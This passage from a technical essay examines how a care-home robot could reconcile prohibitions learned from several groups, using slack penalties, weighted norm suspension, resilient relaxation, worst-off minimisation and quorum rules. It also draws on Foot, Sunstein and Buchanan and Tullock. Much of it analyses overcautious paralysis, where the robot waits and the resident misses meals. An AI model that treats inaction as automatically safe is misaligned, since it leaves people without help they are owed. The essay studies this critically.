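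The care home's manager, staff and residents could settle the order themselves, since there will be no national debate about one corridor. Ten groups can be ranked in more than 3.6 million ways, but most of these orders lead to the same behaviour. The designer can run the procedure under different orders and consult people only about the comparisons that change what the robot does. At this resident's door, the manager, staff and residents would need to decide only which group comes last.

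## Relaxing prohibitions at the least cost

Under a strict order, the robot at the resident's door violates only the prohibitions of the group ranked last. The designer can instead use *relaxation*, which means loosening the groups' prohibitions by measured amounts until some policy becomes acceptable, and choosing the policy that needs the least loosening. The designer must decide how to measure violations and how to add them up across groups, and a small change in either can completely change what the robot does.

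### Slack variables and exact penalties

A *slack variable* $\sigma_i$ is an amount added to group $i$'s violation budget. The program chooses the slack together with the policy and pays a penalty $\kappa$ for every unit of it:

$$\max_{\pi,\ \sigma\ge 0}\ V(\pi)-\kappa\sum_i\sigma_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)\le\epsilon_i+\sigma_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

Some policy always satisfies these constraints, because the slack can be as large as necessary.

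Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, use slack in *model predictive control*, where a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Their controller allows for disturbances of the size seen in past data. Without slack, a larger disturbance can leave the planning problem with no solution, so the controller computes no action and stops working. Drawing on earlier results in optimisation, they state that a finite but large enough penalty on slack, called an *exact* penalty, leaves the solution unchanged whenever the original problem has one.

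The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) gives the same result for convex problems, and adds that violations then occur only when the original problem is infeasible. The linear program for a finite care home is convex, so it has an exact penalty even if the budgets are zero. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

The door example shows how large the penalty has to be.

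| Penalty per unit of slack | Budgets of 0.4 (feasible) | Budgets of 0.3 (infeasible) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Always silent entry, 0.6 over budget | Always silent entry, 0.7 over budget |
| 1.5 | 60% silent entry, 40% knocking, 0.2 over budget | 70% silent entry, 30% knocking, 0.4 over budget |
| Anything above 2 | 40% silent entry, 40% knocking, 20% waiting, within budget | 40% silent entry, 30% knocking, 30% waiting, 0.1 over budget |

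When the penalty is above 2, the robot follows the best compliant policy if the budgets are feasible. If they aren't, it exceeds them by a total of 0.1, the least possible. The threshold is 2 because each unit added to group A's budget lets the robot replace waiting with silent entry and earn 2 more. In the feasible case, this gain is also the largest optimal Lagrange multiplier, and any penalty above that multiplier is exact.

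A penalty on the square of the slack is not exact. It barely rises as the slack first increases from zero, so the robot always uses some slack. With a penalty of $100\sigma_i^2$ and budgets of 0.4, the robot exceeds group A's budget by 1 percentage point and group B's by half a point, although it could comply with both.

Exact penalties preserve paralysis because they change nothing when some policy complies. If the robot must obey only groups A and B, with budgets of zero, it waits at any penalty above 2. At a penalty of 1.5 it enters silently every time, because the reward of 2 exceeds the penalty. A designer who wants the resident to eat must therefore set the penalty below the exact level, where the robot may break a prohibition it could have kept.

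With all three groups and budgets of zero, every policy incurs the same penalty, so the reward decides and the robot always enters silently.

Learning programs can use penalties too. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) report in *Viability of Future Actions* that penalties can turn a constrained problem into an unconstrained one that ordinary reinforcement learning can solve and that approximates the original as closely as desired. They also find that rewarding randomness during training leads policies to keep more future safe actions available, which would help a robot avoid dead ends like the lift.

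If the penalty is too small, the reward dominates each update and the policy may drift out of the permitted region. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) guards against this by first changing the policy until it meets the constraint, and only then improving the reward. At the door with budgets of 0.3, the first step would never finish because no policy can meet the constraint.

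Zanon and Gros stress that their relaxation fixes infeasibility but does not make the system safe. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that a safety filter's strict guarantee does not hold at any step where its slack is positive. Its experiments therefore report how often and how much the filter used slack, separately from how often the system violated a constraint. A care home could keep the same record for each group, so that staff can see whose budget the robot keeps raising.

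### Suspending a norm for a step at a time

Kasenberg and Scheutz apply relaxation to norms that extend over time. They write each norm in *linear temporal logic*, which is ordinary logic plus the operators "at the next step", "at some future step", "at every future step" and "until". A ban on knocking becomes "at every step, the robot is not knocking". They also give each norm a positive weight that expresses its importance.

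The underlying planning method chooses the policy most likely to satisfy a formula. A designer can join several norms into one formula with "and", but if the norms conflict, every policy has probability zero of satisfying it, so all policies tie. A robot that breaks one norm once scores the same as a robot that breaks all of them all day, so the probability can't help the robot choose between policies when norms conflict.

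Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore give the agent an extra choice. At each step it performs an ordinary action and also decides, for each norm, whether to keep or suspend it. A small automaton tracks each norm by recording what past behaviour means for whether the agent can still satisfy the formula. While the agent suspends a norm, that norm's automaton stays where it was, as if the step had not happened. With $x_{i,t}=1$ if the agent suspends norm $i$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, the *violation cost* is

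$$\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_i w_i\,x_{i,t},$$

where $w_i$ is the norm's weight. The agent looks for the policy with the lowest expected violation cost. If an action has an unlucky outcome, the agent goes back over its history, works out which suspensions would account for it most cheaply, and continues from there.

They tested the method on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot in two rooms, with a person who wanders between them. The discount factor was 0.99.

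| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Don't talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Don't get damaged | 200 |
| Don't injure people or allow them to be injured | 40,000 |

When the cleaning norm is the only one in force, no policy can keep the rooms clean forever, because the person makes a new mess in 20% of steps. The robot cleans for as long as its battery allows and suspends the norm while it recharges. If it let the battery run flat, it would have to suspend the norm permanently.

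In another scenario, vacuuming a puddle would damage the robot, but the puddle evaporates in three steps. Waiting costs $1+0.99+0.99^2\approx2.97$, while vacuuming costs 200. So the robot waits and meanwhile cleans up any new mess in the other room.

Broken glass does not evaporate. Vacuuming it damages the robot, but leaving it risks injuring the person, who has a 12.5% chance of changing rooms at each step. Leaving the glass for even one step costs at least $1+0.125\times40{,}000=5{,}001$. The robot vacuums the glass because that costs only 200.

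In the last scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. The robot needs one step to reach them, and there is an 80% chance that the call will still be going on when it arrives, so the interruption has an expected cost of $0.8\times0.99\times5=3.96$. After the warning, the robot leaves the glass where it is and suspends the cleaning norm forever, which adds a cost of $1/(1-0.99)=100$. The total of 103.96 is lower than 200, so the robot interrupts the call.

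Nearly all of that total depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.995, interrupting and then leaving the glass would have a cost of about 204, so the robot would vacuum the glass instead, even though nobody's views on dirt, damage or interruptions had changed. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable. They consider counting only a fixed number of steps, but this is similarly short-sighted. They also consider averaging the cost over an endless future, but then a temporary violation has zero cost.

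The vacuum robot never freezes because cleaning is one of its norms, so staying idle adds to its violation cost. A care-home robot whose only norms are the prohibitions of groups A and B will wait, because waiting has a violation cost of zero. Kasenberg and Scheutz allow a separate program to pursue rewards, but the norms take priority over it, so the designer has to make the delivery a norm too. If a missed meal has a weight of 10, a silent entry 3 and a knock 2, the robot knocks. Weights also prevent tiny risks from overriding a meal, as they can under a strict order. A one-in-a-million chance of a silent entry adds only 0.000003 to the expected violation cost, far less than a missed meal would.

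#### The cost of many norms

The time and memory the method needs grow exponentially with the number of norms. With four norms, the robot has 16 combinations of norms to keep or suspend at each step. With twenty groups that have one norm each, it has more than a million combinations for every ordinary action. The automata also multiply the number of states. If each of the twenty automata needs two states, a care home with 50 locations becomes a problem with about 52 million states. Kasenberg and Scheutz say that the method quickly becomes intractable for moderately sized sets of norms, and suggest looking for heuristics that pick out the relevant ones.

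Plain prohibitions avoid this growth. If a norm only forbids certain state-action pairs, the agent gains nothing by suspending it except at the moment of a violation, and does not have to remember the past. The expected violation cost is then $\sum_i w_iJ_i(\pi)$. The designer can add the groups' weighted costs into one cost function and minimise it with an ordinary planner, so planning for twenty groups is little harder than planning for three. Norms that depend on the past, such as a ban on returning to a resident's room within an hour of waking her, still cause exponential growth.

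Kasenberg and Scheutz build on *minimum-violation planning*, crediting work from 2013 to 2015 by Reyes Castro, Tumova, Lahijanian and their colleagues. Those methods let a plan skip a step of a rule's automaton for a penalty, but they cover only finite plans in deterministic environments. Kasenberg and Scheutz extend the approach to endless tasks and uncertain outcomes. Their method still requires someone to set the weights and assumes that the agent knows the probability of every outcome.

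#### Weights for doubtful prohibitions

Weights can also reflect doubt about whether a prohibition is real. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) does something similar with learned estimates of safety. Several networks estimate how safe a proposed action is, and a filter corrects the action if the estimate falls short of a required level. The more the networks disagree, the less of the shortfall the filter corrects. With the filter's other constants set to 1, it corrects the whole shortfall when the networks agree exactly and half of it when the standard deviation of their estimates is 1.

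A care-home designer could multiply each prohibition's weight by the probability that the group really holds it. A ban on knocking with a weight of 2 and a 25% chance of being real would add 0.5 to the penalty for knocking, whereas the union of prohibitions would rule out knocking altogether. This method also keeps the importance of a rule separate from the strength of the evidence for it. Group C's ban on waiting was the hardest to detect, but with a weight of 10 and a 30% chance of being real, it would still add 3 to the penalty for waiting.

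### Weighing relaxation against reward

An exact penalty loosens prohibitions only as far as necessary. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2024), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, loosen them as far as the extra reward justifies. The designer supplies a cost function $h(\sigma)$ that is zero without relaxation and rises ever more steeply, and the program maximises

$$V(\pi)-h(\sigma)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)\le\epsilon_i+\sigma_i .$$

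Let $V^*(\sigma)$ be the highest reward available once the budgets have grown by $\sigma$. It never falls as the budgets grow, but each further unit of relaxation adds no more than the one before, while costing more. Where $V^*$ is smooth, the two sides balance when

$$\frac{\partial V^*}{\partial\sigma_i}=\frac{\partial h}{\partial\sigma_i}\quad\text{for every } i.$$

Ding and colleagues call this point a *resilient equilibrium*, after the way ecosystems adapt to disruption. They prove that one exists, and that it is unique if $h$ is strictly convex. The idea comes from *Resilient Constrained Learning* by Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, which concerns requirements such as fairness and robustness in machine learning generally.

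The multipliers stay bounded even when the original budgets are infeasible, because the Slater condition has to hold only for the relaxed constraints.

The next table applies the method to the door, with budgets of 0.3 and the cost $h(\sigma)=\alpha\sum_i\sigma_i^2$.

| $\alpha$ | Silent entry | Knocking | Waiting | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.40 |
| 15 | 36.7% | 33.3% | 30% | 1.07 |
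| 30 | 35% | 33.3% | 31.7% | 1.03 |
| 300 | 33.5% | 33.3% | 33.2% | 1.00 |

As the cost of relaxation rises, the shares approach one third each. A squared cost spreads the violations among the groups because one large relaxation costs more than several small ones.

This method can also reduce paralysis. When the robot must obey only groups A and B, with budgets of zero and $\alpha=5$, it enters silently in 20% of deliveries, knocks in 10% and waits in the rest. At $\alpha=1.5$ it never waits. But the method also weakens prohibitions that cause no difficulty. Groups A and C both accept knocking, yet with budgets of zero and $\alpha=5$ the robot enters silently in 10% of deliveries, because the extra reward outweighs the penalty for breaking the prohibition.

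Ding and colleagues give two algorithms that adjust the policy, the relaxation and the multipliers together. The guarantee for the simpler one, ResPG-PD, applies to averages over all of training. The other, ResOPG-PD, uses predictions to damp oscillations, and under further assumptions its latest policy converges to an optimal one. Engineers would normally install the latest policy.

Their experiments start from requirements that no policy can meet. In a random problem with 20 states and five actions, they required a total of at least 8 on a secondary measure whose maximum was 5.56. Both algorithms approached the optimal policy and relaxation when $\alpha$ was 0.2 or 1. When $\alpha$ was 0.03, ResOPG-PD converged but ResPG-PD oscillated. A higher cost of relaxation led to less relaxation, as the theory predicts.

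In another experiment, an agent moves among three locations. It earns reward at one and must spend a minimum time at each of the other two. With a discount factor of 0.9, total discounted time is 10. One requirement is 7 and the other is 7.5, so the agent cannot meet both. The two algorithms relaxed both requirements, one more than the other.

The largest experiment sets the same minimum requirements for a robot on a 10-by-10 grid. Without relaxation, the algorithm learned a policy that did not monitor the rewarded area. Relaxing the requirements produced a policy that monitored all three areas and earned more reward. This suggests that an agent trained against infeasible constraints can fail at its task without satisfying the constraints either. But these are small simulations, and the requirements are minimum visiting times, not prohibitions learned from people. Ding and colleagues leave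 learning from samples and more general function approximation to future work.

### Relaxing rules while the agent is running

In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, Wu and Lyu (2026) restore feasibility each time a controller plans. Their example is a self-driving car in a partly blocked lane that has to give way to an ambulance, stay on its side of a double yellow line and keep its distance from obstacles. If no manoeuvre satisfies all three rules, an ordinary controller may fall back on stopping, which blocks the ambulance. Wu and Lyu cite reports of robotaxis obstructing an ambulance in San Francisco and of a similar event in Austin.

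The designer divides the rules into negotiable and non-negotiable ones. The program keeps the non-negotiable rules strict and finds the smallest total relaxation of the others, $\Delta_{\min}$, that makes some plan possible. If $\Delta_{\min}$ is zero, the rules do not conflict.

Several plans may need the same total relaxation but distribute it differently among the rules. At the door with budgets of 0.3, $\Delta_{\min}$ is 0.1, which the robot can add to any one group's budget or divide among the groups. Wu and Lyu add a second stage, which compares plans whose total relaxation is at most $\Delta_{\min}$ plus an allowance. For the car, it scores the risk to each road user as the probability of a collision times its severity times the person's vulnerability. It then discards a plan if another is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. The program can show how the remaining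 plans compare on these measures, but somebody still has to choose one.

### Total violation and the worst-off group

Instead of the total, the designer can minimise the largest amount by which any group's violations exceed its budget:

$$\min_{\pi,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\pi)\le\epsilon_i+t\ \text{ for every } i.$$

This is another linear program. With budgets of 0.3 at the door, the answer is $t=1/30$, since raising each budget to one third makes the sum 1. The robot then chooses between entering silently, knocking and waiting with equal probability. This policy also has the smallest possible total relaxation, so protecting the worst-off group doesn't increase the total. With budgets of zero, every policy has a total of 1, and only the worst-off rule singles out the equal division.

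In other cases the two aims conflict. Suppose the robot can reach the kitchen by an east corridor, where it disturbs one group, or a west corridor, where it disturbs nine. To minimise total violations, it always goes east, so the east group bears every violation. To minimise the worst-off group's violations, it takes each corridor half the time. This cuts the east group's violations from 100% of trips to 50%, but raises the expected number of groups disturbed per trip from one to five. The east group could reasonably object to the first policy, and the nine west groups to the second.

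The worst-off rule also fails when the robot cannot help one group at all. If a group objects to any motor noise and the motor is never silent, that group's violation rate is 100% under every policy. All policies then tie, including those that needlessly violate other groups' prohibitions. The designer can fix this by minimising the largest excess first, then minimising the second largest among the tied policies, and so on.

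Equal violation rates can cause unequal harm. If each group's prohibition is violated in a third of deliveries, the resident misses a third of her meals, because violating group C's prohibition means waiting instead of delivering the meal. If a violation of C's prohibition counts ten times as much as a violation of either of the others and all budgets are zero, minimising the largest weighted violation reduces waiting to about 5% of deliveries and raises silent entry and knocking to about 48% each. Minimising the weighted total instead eliminates waiting. Groups A and B are then tied, so the robot chooses between silent entry and knocking by reward and always enters silently.

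### Objections to adding up violations

Adding up violations assumes that the wrongs are comparable. Gaurav and colleagues note that multiplying a cost and its threshold by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged, so they fix the threshold in advance and learn only the cost. This is harmless in their work, which considers one constraint at a time. But when costs are learned from several groups, doubling one group's cost and threshold also doubles its slack, which makes the robot more reluctant to violate that group's prohibition even though the prohibition hasn't changed. Counting every violation as 1 fixes the scale, but it also treats startling a resident as exactly as bad as waking everyone along the corridor.

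Small errors in the weights matter most when the robot minimises the weighted total of violations. Suppose group A's weight is 1, the other groups' weights are 1.01, and all budgets are zero. A robot minimising the total violates A's prohibition in every delivery. A robot protecting the worst-off group violates it in 33.6% of deliveries, compared with 33.3% if the weights were equal. Protecting the worst-off group also requires comparable weights, but small errors in them matter much less.

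The results also depend on how the designer or a clustering program divides people into groups. Suppose a program splits the day staff into two groups. The table shows what the robot does at the door with budgets of zero.

| Division of group A | Least total violation | Least violation for the worst-off group |
|---|---|---|
| One group | Any action | One third for each of A, B and C |
| Two groups, each with both prohibitions | Never silent entry or leaving the tray | One third, as before |
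| One group forbids silent entry, the other forbids leaving the tray | Any action | One quarter for each of the four groups |

Splitting the day staff into two identical groups doubles their weight in the total, because each silent entry then violates two groups' prohibitions, but it doesn't affect the worst-off rule. If the day staff are instead split into one group per prohibition, the total still treats all five actions alike, but the worst-off rule lets the robot violate one of their two prohibitions in half of all deliveries rather than a third.

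If groups are weighted by their number of members, splitting a group into two halves with identical prohibitions doesn't change the total, because each half has half the weight. But the agent would then always violate the smallest group's prohibition at the door, however strongly its members objected.

Finally, some prohibitions may not allow a lottery, and a budget limits violations only on average. The night staff might accept noise on one delivery in three, but Group C could not be expected to accept that a resident who has just taken medication goes without food one time in three, however fairly the robot draws lots. Taking turns would give each group exactly 30 violations over 90 deliveries, whereas a random draw could easily give one group 35 or 40. But taking turns would not reduce the harm of each missed meal.

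The designer can respond by making group C's prohibition non-negotiable, as in Wu and Lyu's method. The robot then never waits. If it protects the worse-off of the other two groups, it violates A's prohibition half the time and B's the other half. Both groups' budgets then have to rise from 0.3 to 0.5, which is six times the increase needed when all three groups shared the violations. If A's prohibition also becomes non-negotiable, the robot always violates B's, as it would if B's ranked last in a strict order. If all three are non-negotiable, none can be relaxed and the problem is infeasible again.

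## Whether an agent should obey every group

Ranking and relaxation both start by applying every group's prohibitions and then determine which ones the agent may violate. A designer could first ask why all of them should apply. The argument for applying the union of prohibitions has four premises.

1. Each group's prohibition has a claim on the agent.
2. Breaking a prohibition is worse than forgoing a benefit.
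3. Doing nothing breaks no prohibition.
4. The prohibitions the agent has inferred are the ones the groups hold.

If all four premises are true, the agent should obey every group, because its list of prohibitions is accurate, every entry counts, the agent can always comply by doing nothing, and whatever it loses by complying matters less than a violation would. The premises must hold without exception. If one is only usually true, the argument shows only that the agent should usually obey every group.

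### Where a group's rule applies

A prohibition can protect people who are present even when the group that holds it is absent. The day staff avoid silent entry because it startles residents, and a resident may be just as startled at night, after those staff have gone home. If the robot dropped the rule when their shift ended, it would be treating a protection for residents as a personal preference of the staff. The robot also doesn't know the reason for most of the rules it infers, so applying them everywhere is the safer guess.

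But some reasons depend on the setting. The night staff never knock because people are asleep. If the robot's state records the door but not the hour, the robot will also apply the ban on knocking at noon, when people are awake. Liu and colleagues give a similar example from motorway merging, where cars can safely drive closer together in slow, dense traffic and good weather than at high speed in bad weather.

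Groups also hold some rules only for themselves. Suppose one wing of the home houses retired monks who keep silent at meals but don't mind if a nurse talks. A robot that watches the monks will correctly infer that they prohibit talking at meals, but they don't apply this rule to nurses or robots. The robot could learn that from recordings of how the monks react to a talkative visitor, but not from recordings of them eating alone.

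The robot therefore has reason to obey a group's prohibition only if the reason behind it applies where the robot is and the group expects outsiders to follow it. Taking the union of all the groups' prohibitions treats every one as if it met both conditions.

### Harm done and benefits forgone

Many moral philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Philippa Foot compared a driver who, hurrying to save five people, passes a sixth who dies for lack of help, with a driver who can reach the five only by running over someone trapped on the road. Five people live and one dies in both cases, but most people think the driver may pass the sixth person and may not run over the trapped one. By the same reasoning, a robot that enters silently does something to the resident, while one that waits outside with her soup only fails to help her.

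The distinction is less clear for a robot with a job. Foot's driver has no particular duty to the sixth person, but a carer employed to feed a resident is guilty of neglect if he doesn't. If the home replaces that carer with a robot that waits in the corridor, the resident is worse off than she was before. Whether a missed meal counts as a harm or a forgone benefit depends on what she was entitled to expect.

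The size of the harms also matters. Foot's cases compare one death with another, and someone can accept her verdict on them without believing that any harm done, however small, is worse than any harm allowed. Justifying the union requires that stronger claim. At the resident's door, the robot would have to avoid startling her even if she would otherwise take strong medication on an empty stomach.

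The stronger claim may seem plausible because of *loss aversion*, people's tendency to dislike losses far more than they like equal gains, which Sunstein (2003) discusses in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. When people judge a risky activity, they notice the harm it might do and overlook the benefits they would miss without it. His example is the approval of new medicines. Long testing protects patients from unsafe drugs but also keeps effective ones from patients who need them. A robot that learns only prohibitions from recordings of a care home can have the same blind spot, because it learns what each group avoids but not what the residents need.

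### Whether doing nothing is safe

Waiting has an advantage over the other four actions at the door because the robot can still knock after waiting a minute, but it can't undo waking people along the corridor with a knock. As shown earlier, a null action that no group forbids also guarantees that some policy complies with every prohibition.

The guarantee disappears once a group forbids waiting, as group C does. Sunstein finds the same problem in a strong *precautionary principle*, which requires regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He rejects it because "it leads in no direction at all". A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal, which has its own risks, so the principle counts against both the ban and the power stations. He calls this paralysing, but the problem is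 infeasibility, because the principle also forbids inaction.

Sunstein gives the example of a proposed limit on arsenic in American drinking water, which would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as five lives annually, or more than a hundred. Some researchers estimate that regulation causes one death for every $7.25 million spent, because it makes people poorer. Another estimate is one death for every $15 million. By these figures, the arsenic limit could cause between 13 and 28 deaths a year. Sunstein doesn't endorse either estimate, but he only needs such deaths to be possible, because the strong principle treats a possible harm as a reason to forbid the policy that might cause it.

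The care home is only partly comparable to the strong precautionary principle. Almost every policy carries some risk to somebody, so the strong principle forbids nearly every option in almost any situation. A union of prohibitions is a definite list, and inaction violates it only if some group prohibits inaction. With groups A and B alone, the agent can wait without violating any prohibition. A designer can therefore test whether a particular union is infeasible, whereas Sunstein can reject the strong principle without examining each case.

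Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the principle, in which the response depends on the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify further research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence regulation. A designer could handle doubtful prohibitions the same way. If the evidence for a prohibition is weak, the robot could ask about it. If the evidence is moderate, the robot could avoid the action whenever it has another way to do the task. It would treat the action as forbidden only if the evidence is strong.

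The union has no such grades, so it depends on every inferred prohibition being real. False prohibitions accumulate across groups, and the small harms from obeying them add up. This weakens the argument for obeying doubtful prohibitions on the ground that a needless precaution does little harm. Obeying a real prohibition at least benefits the people who hold it, but if nobody objects to the robot calling the resident out, a ban on calling protects no one and may make her miss lunch.

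### A veto for every group

The union also works as a voting rule, under which the robot may perform an act only if no group objects. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyse the cost of such a rule in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They imagine a person deciding in advance how many of a community's $N$ members must agree before the community acts. This person expects two costs from requiring $N_a$ members to agree.

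- The *external cost* $C(N_a)$ comes from decisions that others make against the person's interests. It falls as $N_a$ rises and reaches zero at unanimity, when the person can block anything harmful.
- The *decision-making cost* $D(N_a)$ is the time and effort that agreement takes. It rises with $N_a$, and steeply near unanimity.

The best rule requires the agreement of $K$ members, where $K$ is the value of $N_a$ that minimises

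$$C(N_a)+D(N_a).$$

Unanimity would be the best rule if decision-making had no costs. The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, illustrates this with a curve of net benefits that peaks when everyone must agree.

Decision-making costs rise so steeply because of holdouts. Under majority rule, a coalition can replace a member who demands too much. Unanimity gives each member a monopoly on an essential resource, their own consent, so each can try to claim the whole gain from the agreement. Buchanan and Tullock think that bargaining costs in a large group might approach infinity if they include the value of agreements that people never reach.

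Buchanan and Tullock also give the best defence of the veto. Some decisions, such as those that change property rights, could hurt a person so badly that only a rule close to unanimity offers enough protection. Without such a rule, the person may prefer that the community not act at all. In the care home, a group could reasonably want a veto over the robot opening the medicine store, but the argument is weaker for a tray on the floor. They conclude that different kinds of decision call for different voting rules, while the union gives every group a veto over everything.

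The analogy doesn't extend to bargaining. The groups in the recordings don't know they have a veto, so they can't hold out for a better offer, but they can't accept one either. A night nurse might agree to knocking at noon in return for silence after ten, but a robot with only recordings of her can't make that deal. The union therefore avoids the effort of bargaining but loses all the benefits of the agreements it could have produced. People in Buchanan and Tullock's model can also keep acting privately when they can't agree on collective action, but a robot that must obey all three groups at the door has no such fallback.

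A second comparison comes from property law. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons*, Heller (1998) asks why many Moscow shops stood empty while kiosks outside were full of goods. In a commons, such as a fishery, many people may use a resource and nobody can exclude the others, so they overuse it. Heller calls the reverse an *anticommons*, in which many owners can each exclude the others and nobody has an effective right to use the resource, so it goes to waste. Under the union, the resident's door resembles an anticommons because each group can rule out some uses of it but none can authorise any.

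The Moscow evidence is disputed. Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, argues that other causes explain the kiosks better. A kiosk needs less investment than a shop, which matters when credit is scarce, and taxes, corruption and organised crime all discouraged larger businesses. The door example doesn't depend on this dispute, because removing every prohibited action from the agent's options leaves none. But an engineer who finds a robot standing idle can't assume that too many vetoes are the cause, since it could also be poor training or a flat battery.

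Heller's owners also differ from the groups because they hold legal rights. Someone can try to collect those rights into a usable bundle, although Heller says this can be "brutal and slow". No one can buy the night staff's objection to knocking. His recommendation that policymakers pay attention to the content of rights as well as their clarity applies more easily to the groups. "No knocking between ten and six" would protect the night staff's residents just as well as "no knocking" does, and it would let the robot knock at lunchtime.

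### Requiring several groups to agree

A *quorum rule* forbids an act only if at least $k$ groups forbid it, so no single group has a veto when $k>1$. With $k=1$ the rule is the union of the groups' prohibitions, and with $k=n$ it forbids only what every group forbids. Some towns use a similar rule for exceptions to zoning law, as Buchanan and Tullock describe in *The Costs of Decision-Making*. Owners of 20% of the nearby property can block an exception, so an applicant needs consent from the owners of about 80%, which is much easier to get than everyone's. With a 20% threshold and ten groups of equal weight, two groups must object to block an act. With three groups, each is a third of the total, so each would still have a veto.

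With a quorum of two, the robot may take any of the five actions at the resident's door, because only one group forbids each. It enters silently because that earns the highest reward, and none of the five prohibitions restricts it, as was the case when it pooled the recordings.

A quorum works better when many groups share the same prohibitions and the learner's mistakes are scattered. Suppose there are ten groups, and each group's list wrongly forbids a given harmless act with probability 0.1, independently of the others. When some groups really do prohibit an act, each of their lists includes the prohibition with probability 0.9, while the other groups openly perform the act.

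| Groups needed to forbid an act | Harmless acts left | Chance of enforcing a rule that one group holds | Chance of enforcing a rule that three groups hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the union) | 35% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 74% | 0% | 97% |
| 3 | 93% | 0% | 73% |

Requiring a prohibition to be held by two groups instead of one before the agent obeys it more than doubles the harmless acts left to the agent and hardly affects rules that three groups share. The only groups that lose out are those whose rules nobody else holds, such as the only residents of a particular faith, because the agent always disregards those rules, however serious the matter is to them.

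The quorum rule also limits how many actions the groups can rule out. In a state with $m$ actions, where the groups' lists contain $T$ prohibitions in total, at most $T/k$ actions can be forbidden, because each requires at least $k$ prohibitions. At least one action remains if $T<km$. Under a quorum of two, the five prohibitions at the door could forbid at most two of the five actions, however the groups distributed them. This guarantee applies to each state separately, and the only remaining action may be to wait.

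Like the total of violations, the result depends on how the designer divides people into groups. If a program splits the day staff into two identical groups, their prohibitions on entering silently and on leaving the tray each reach a quorum of two, and the robot knocks or calls instead. Counting only groups that learned their customs independently would prevent this, but recordings may not show who learned from whom.

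The designer could follow Buchanan and Tullock's advice and set different quorums for different kinds of act. One group's objection might be enough to forbid anything that could injure someone, while a ban on noise or untidiness would require objections from two groups. With a quorum of one for waiting and two for everything else, the robot at the door never waits and always delivers the meal. Somebody has to decide which acts are dangerous, since this can't be determined from the recordings alone.

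### Applying the rules that fit the context

The designer can keep each group's prohibitions separate and apply only those that fit the situation, instead of counting objections. For example, group A's rules might apply during the day, group B's at night, both during shift handovers, and group C's whenever a resident has just taken medication.

| Situation | Groups in force | Actions permitted at the door | Best reward |
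|---|---|---|---|
| Day, no medication | A | Knock, call, wait | 1 |
| Day, medication | A and C | Knock, call | 1 |
| Night, medication | B and C | Enter silently, leave the tray | 2 |
| Handover, no medication | A and B | Wait | 0 |
| Handover, medication | A, B and C | None | – |

A and B seldom apply together, so most of the conflict disappears without anyone relaxing a prohibition. To avoid the conflict this way when the recordings are unlabelled, the robot first has to work out which group each one belongs to.

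#### Separating mixed recordings

The method of Qiao and colleagues trains a *density model*, which estimates how often each type of demonstrator performs each action in each state. Write $p(s,a\mid z)$ for the estimate for type $z$. If all types are equally common, the probability that type $z$ produced trajectory $\tau$ is

$$p(z\mid\tau)=\frac{\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}p(s,a\mid z)}{\sum_{z'}\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}p(s,a\mid z')}.$$

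Suppose the model has learned that day staff wait at 16% of doors and night staff at 9%, and that only day staff knock. A recording of someone waiting at one door is weak evidence, giving a probability of about 64% that the person is day staff. If the same person then knocks at the next door, the probability rises to nearly 100%. A program that classified each step separately would still assign a probability of about 64% to the person who waited being day staff. In the theory behind the method, two different policies can't have the same occupancy measure, so the types can be told apart with enough observed behaviour.

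At the start, the program knows neither the types nor their constraints, so it improves its estimates of both in rounds.

1. It generates behaviour with its current policy for each type and fits the density model to the results.
2. It assigns each human recording to the type that makes it most probable.
3. For each type, it learns a function that estimates the probability that an action is safe for that type.
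4. It retrains each type's policy to earn reward within the learned constraint, with a bonus for behaviour that is typical of its own type and unlike the others.

The program repeats these steps until the policies reproduce the recordings. To test its robustness, Qiao and colleagues gave 20% of the recordings random wrong labels in the first round, and the program recovered from the errors.

The main experiments use two types of simulated robot, one that moves forward and one that moves backward, each with its own danger zone. The table compares the paper's method with an earlier one that learns a single constraint for both types. Each pair of numbers shows how often the two types violated their constraints.

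| Simulated robot | Danger zones for the two types | Single constraint | Separate constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Below −3; above 3 | 100%; 50% | 0%; 0% |
| Ant | Below −3; above 3 | 0%; 67% | 0%; 0% |
| Swimmer | Below −0.01; above 0.01 | 79%; 100% | 55%; 28% |
| Walker | Below −0.1; above 0.1 | 100%; 100% | 31%; 25% |

Separate constraints helped in nearly every case, but the swimmer and the walker still had violation rates of 25% to 55%, which would be far too high for a care home. The standard deviations for those two robots were also large, at around 20 percentage points over three training runs.

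Qiao and colleagues did not test a union, but their danger zones imply its effect. A half-cheetah that obeyed both types' prohibitions would have to stay between −3 and 3. The swimmer, which is meant to travel forward or backward, would be confined to a strip 0.02 units wide and could hardly move.

A preliminary test with recordings of motorway traffic is less extreme. One type of car keeps at least 20 metres from the vehicle ahead and the other at least 40. The learned policies for the first type stayed above 20 metres, and those for the second mostly stayed above 40. A union of the two rules would require every car to keep at least 40 metres, which is possible on a clear road. The first type would mainly lose some speed or road space.

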